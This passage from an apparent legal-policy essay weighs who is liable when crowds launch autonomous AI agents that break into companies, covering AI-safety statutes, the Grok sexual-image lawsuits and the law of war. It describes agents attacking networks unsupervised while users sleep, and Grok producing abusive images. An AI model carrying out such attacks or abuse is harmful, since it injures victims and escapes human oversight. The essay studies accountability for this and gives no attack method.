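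In 2018, Congress kept the relative-role rule for cases about trading child abuse images but required each defendant to pay at least $3,000. In the agents' case, splitting the damage equally would mean each participant owed each of the 50 companies only $50, too little for any of them to find worth collecting. With a minimum of $3,000 per victim, each participant would owe $150,000, including the 950 whose agents failed to break into anything.

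The relative-role rule fits these break-ins poorly because most of the damage can be traced to one person's agent. Amy's losses came from all the possessors together, and nobody could tell which part Paroline had caused. A flooding attack is much more like her case. If the judge who made Eric Rosol repay $183,000 for one minute of flooding had applied the rule, the bill would probably have been far smaller. The rule would also suit agents that pool their findings, so that one agent breaks in through a weakness that twenty others helped to find.

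### What counts as a catastrophe for an AI developer

The victims might prefer to sue the company whose model ran the agents, since it has more money than the participants and is easier to find. Two American state laws regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main duties in *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, concern "catastrophic risk". The act sets the same threshold as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few things in that incident, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and does not count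 falls in a company's share price as damage.

The 50 break-ins fall far outside both laws. Their combined cost is a quarter of one per cent of the $1 billion threshold, and each would have to cost $20 million for them to reach it. Even then, a court would have to treat 50 attacks on 50 companies as one "incident", a word neither act defines. Attacks by unconnected people probably wouldn't count together, but these followed from one instruction, which is a reasonable argument for treating them as one incident.

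The agents' attacks could meet the requirement of no meaningful oversight because the participants went to bed. If the participants had approved every step, the same attacks would fall outside that part of the definition. Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover a crowd that uses smaller models.

The reporting duties depend on the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, but harm from misuse generally counts as such an incident only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The developer in this example could learn about all 50 break-ins and have no duty under either act to report them.

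The limit, with good reason, keeps the laws focused on disasters. Over a billion people use AI, and if lawmakers added up every fraud and break-in committed with a popular model's help, most large developers might cross the threshold in an ordinary year. A narrower change would be to count attacks together when they follow a common instruction within, say, a month. California isn't due to consider this, because its yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of that state's act.

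These laws would not compensate victims in any case. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under the act, and a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible. Developers can also be penalised for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to look for coordinated misuse would take on a duty that the laws' definitions alone don't impose.

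### The cases over Grok

The legal action over the sexualised images that Grok made for X's users is the closest precedent for holding a provider accountable for misuse by large numbers of people. It has mostly consisted of a European investigation of the service as a whole and American lawsuits by people shown in the images.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. This suits harm by crowds, because a regulator can consider everything that happened on the platform, even if no single incident was large enough to count. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although Grok was part of X's service or closely tied to it. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

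The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026, nearly a year after the images appeared. That week an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules, and worries that a failure in this case would make it harder to act on less clearly illegal material. The doubt seems fair, but a specific ban is easier to apply than a duty to assess risks, and a company can't avoid the ban by leaving a product out of a report.

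In the United States, women whose images Grok altered have brought a proposed class action, which would cover many victims in one case. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether xAI is liable. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train the model further.

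A newer case shows why a victim of a crowd might sue the provider. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI on 18 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph of her and asked Grok for sexual images, and that Grok posted them, including some without her hijab. She also alleges that after she complained, X hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else. To sue the accounts instead, she would have to identify each owner and prove that person's small share of the harm, whereas one company made and published all the images. The court has not yet tested her claims.

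Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the company also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such a lawsuit may deter others, and it supports the company's position that the users who request such images are at fault.

A separate class action could matter more for crowds that use open-weight models. It names both Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI, which makes image generators (Huo, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that Stability AI released an early model without adequate safeguards and that other developers could get around the safeguards it had (SC Media, *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*, 2026). If that claim succeeds, developers might be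 liable for what people do with models they can no longer control.

The companies that the 50 agents broke into would have a weaker case than the women. Grok's users asked openly for images that were plainly abusive, and Grok published them on a site under the same ownership. But a request to examine a company's network could come from someone the company hired to test it. The companies would have a stronger case if the provider had seen 1,000 accounts paste in the same instruction and done nothing.

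### If the campaign is part of a war

Now suppose the agents attack the suppliers of a country at war, and the participants support its enemy. In wartime, forces may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A participant who takes a direct part can therefore be lawfully attacked, including possibly by missile.

The most influential test of direct participation comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

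- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation.** The act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The person designed the act to support one side by harming the other.

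Many of the 50 break-ins would fail the first condition. Under the ICRC's guidance, manipulating computer networks without any military effect doesn't meet it, even if it seriously disrupts commerce. Stopping fuel deliveries to the front would meet the condition, but copying a boot manufacturer's customer list wouldn't.

A participant's help doesn't have to be decisive to meet the second condition. The ICRC gives the example of one of several lookouts at an ambush, who takes a direct part even if the others could have managed alone. A member of a crowd can therefore meet the condition even if the attack would have succeeded without them. Recruiting people is usually too indirect to count, unless the recruiter enlists them for a predetermined hostile act. An organiser who gives only a broad goal could argue that no hostile act was predetermined.

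Saito and colleagues argue that the causation test fails when an agent makes the important decisions after its user has left. They compare three scenarios. In the first, a volunteer asks a chatbot to help write a flooding script, then runs it personally. In the second, a hacktivist uses an agent to attack a system but approves each step. Both people cause the harm directly. In the third, a hacktivist tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses at a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them to work alone for hours or days.

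Saito and colleagues conclude that this last hacktivist doesn't satisfy either form of direct causation. The harm comes many steps after the launch. The hacktivist isn't part of a joint operation either, because no other person takes part and the details of the attack don't exist until the agents work them out. The test would therefore treat the hacktivist like a weapons scientist or a factory worker, who contribute only indirectly and keep their protection. It is also unclear when the participation starts and stops, since the agents may keep attacking while their user is asleep.

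Their proposal is to record how much the person decided at the start, on a five-level scale:

| Level | The person specifies | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing important |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The exact technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A range of possible targets | Which targets to attack, and how |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution |

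Companies that host agents could log the level alongside the customer's identity. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that these logs would miss hacktivists who run agents on their own computers, and that people could disguise a broad goal by splitting it across several requests. Companies would also have little commercial reason to keep them.

The scale is hard to apply even to their own example. They place the third scenario at Level 5, but the hacktivist in it names an organisation and leaves the agents to choose machines and methods, which sounds more like Level 4. They consider Level 4 cases contestable but still manageable under the existing test. The 1,000 participants are a clearer example of Level 5 because their agents chose the companies too.

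The strongest objection is that the ICRC's test already covers weapons that take effect after their user has left. Its guidance treats mines, timed devices and computer network attacks as direct causes of harm, however long the delay. Saito and colleagues reply that a mine or a computer worm carries out decisions that a person built into it, whereas an AI agent makes new decisions.

That difference is real, but it may not matter much for this test. A shell made by a factory worker does harm only if someone else decides to fire it, whereas an agent with orders to attack needs no further human decision once a participant starts it. Under the guidance, an act is also judged by the harm one can reasonably expect from it, and anyone who orders an attack on a military supplier expects harm to that supplier. Starting the agent therefore seems closer to planting a bomb than to making its parts. The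 objection is weaker for vague goals, where the participant may not have foreseen the kind of target the agent chose.

A person who isn't taking a direct part can still break the law of war. In 2023, the ICRC (2023) published eight rules for civilian hackers:

1. Do not direct cyberattacks against civilian objects.
2. Do not use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
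3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.
4. Do not carry out any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things that people need to survive, such as drinking water systems, or that could release dangerous forces, such as dams.
6. Do not threaten violence in order to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break the law of war.
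8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

In these rules, an "attack" means an operation likely to hurt people or to damage or disable something, so copying a company's files doesn't count. The fourth rule is broader, so an agent that chose a military hospital as its target would break it by copying a single file.

Participants who leave their agents unattended, for example while they sleep, would have particular trouble with the third rule. The ICRC expects hackers to research the likely effects of an attack beforehand, and to stop if they don't understand the consequences or if civilians would suffer excessively. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) adds that civilians who carry out cyber operations in a war have to find out what the law requires, so not knowing the law is a poor excuse.

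Government officials must not encourage civilians to attack civilian objects, whether through Telegram or any other channel. If a ministry posts instructions for an attack and directs the campaign, the state is responsible for any violations of international law that participants commit under its direction. A state that does not direct the participants must still take feasible steps to stop violations by people on its territory, whichever side they support.
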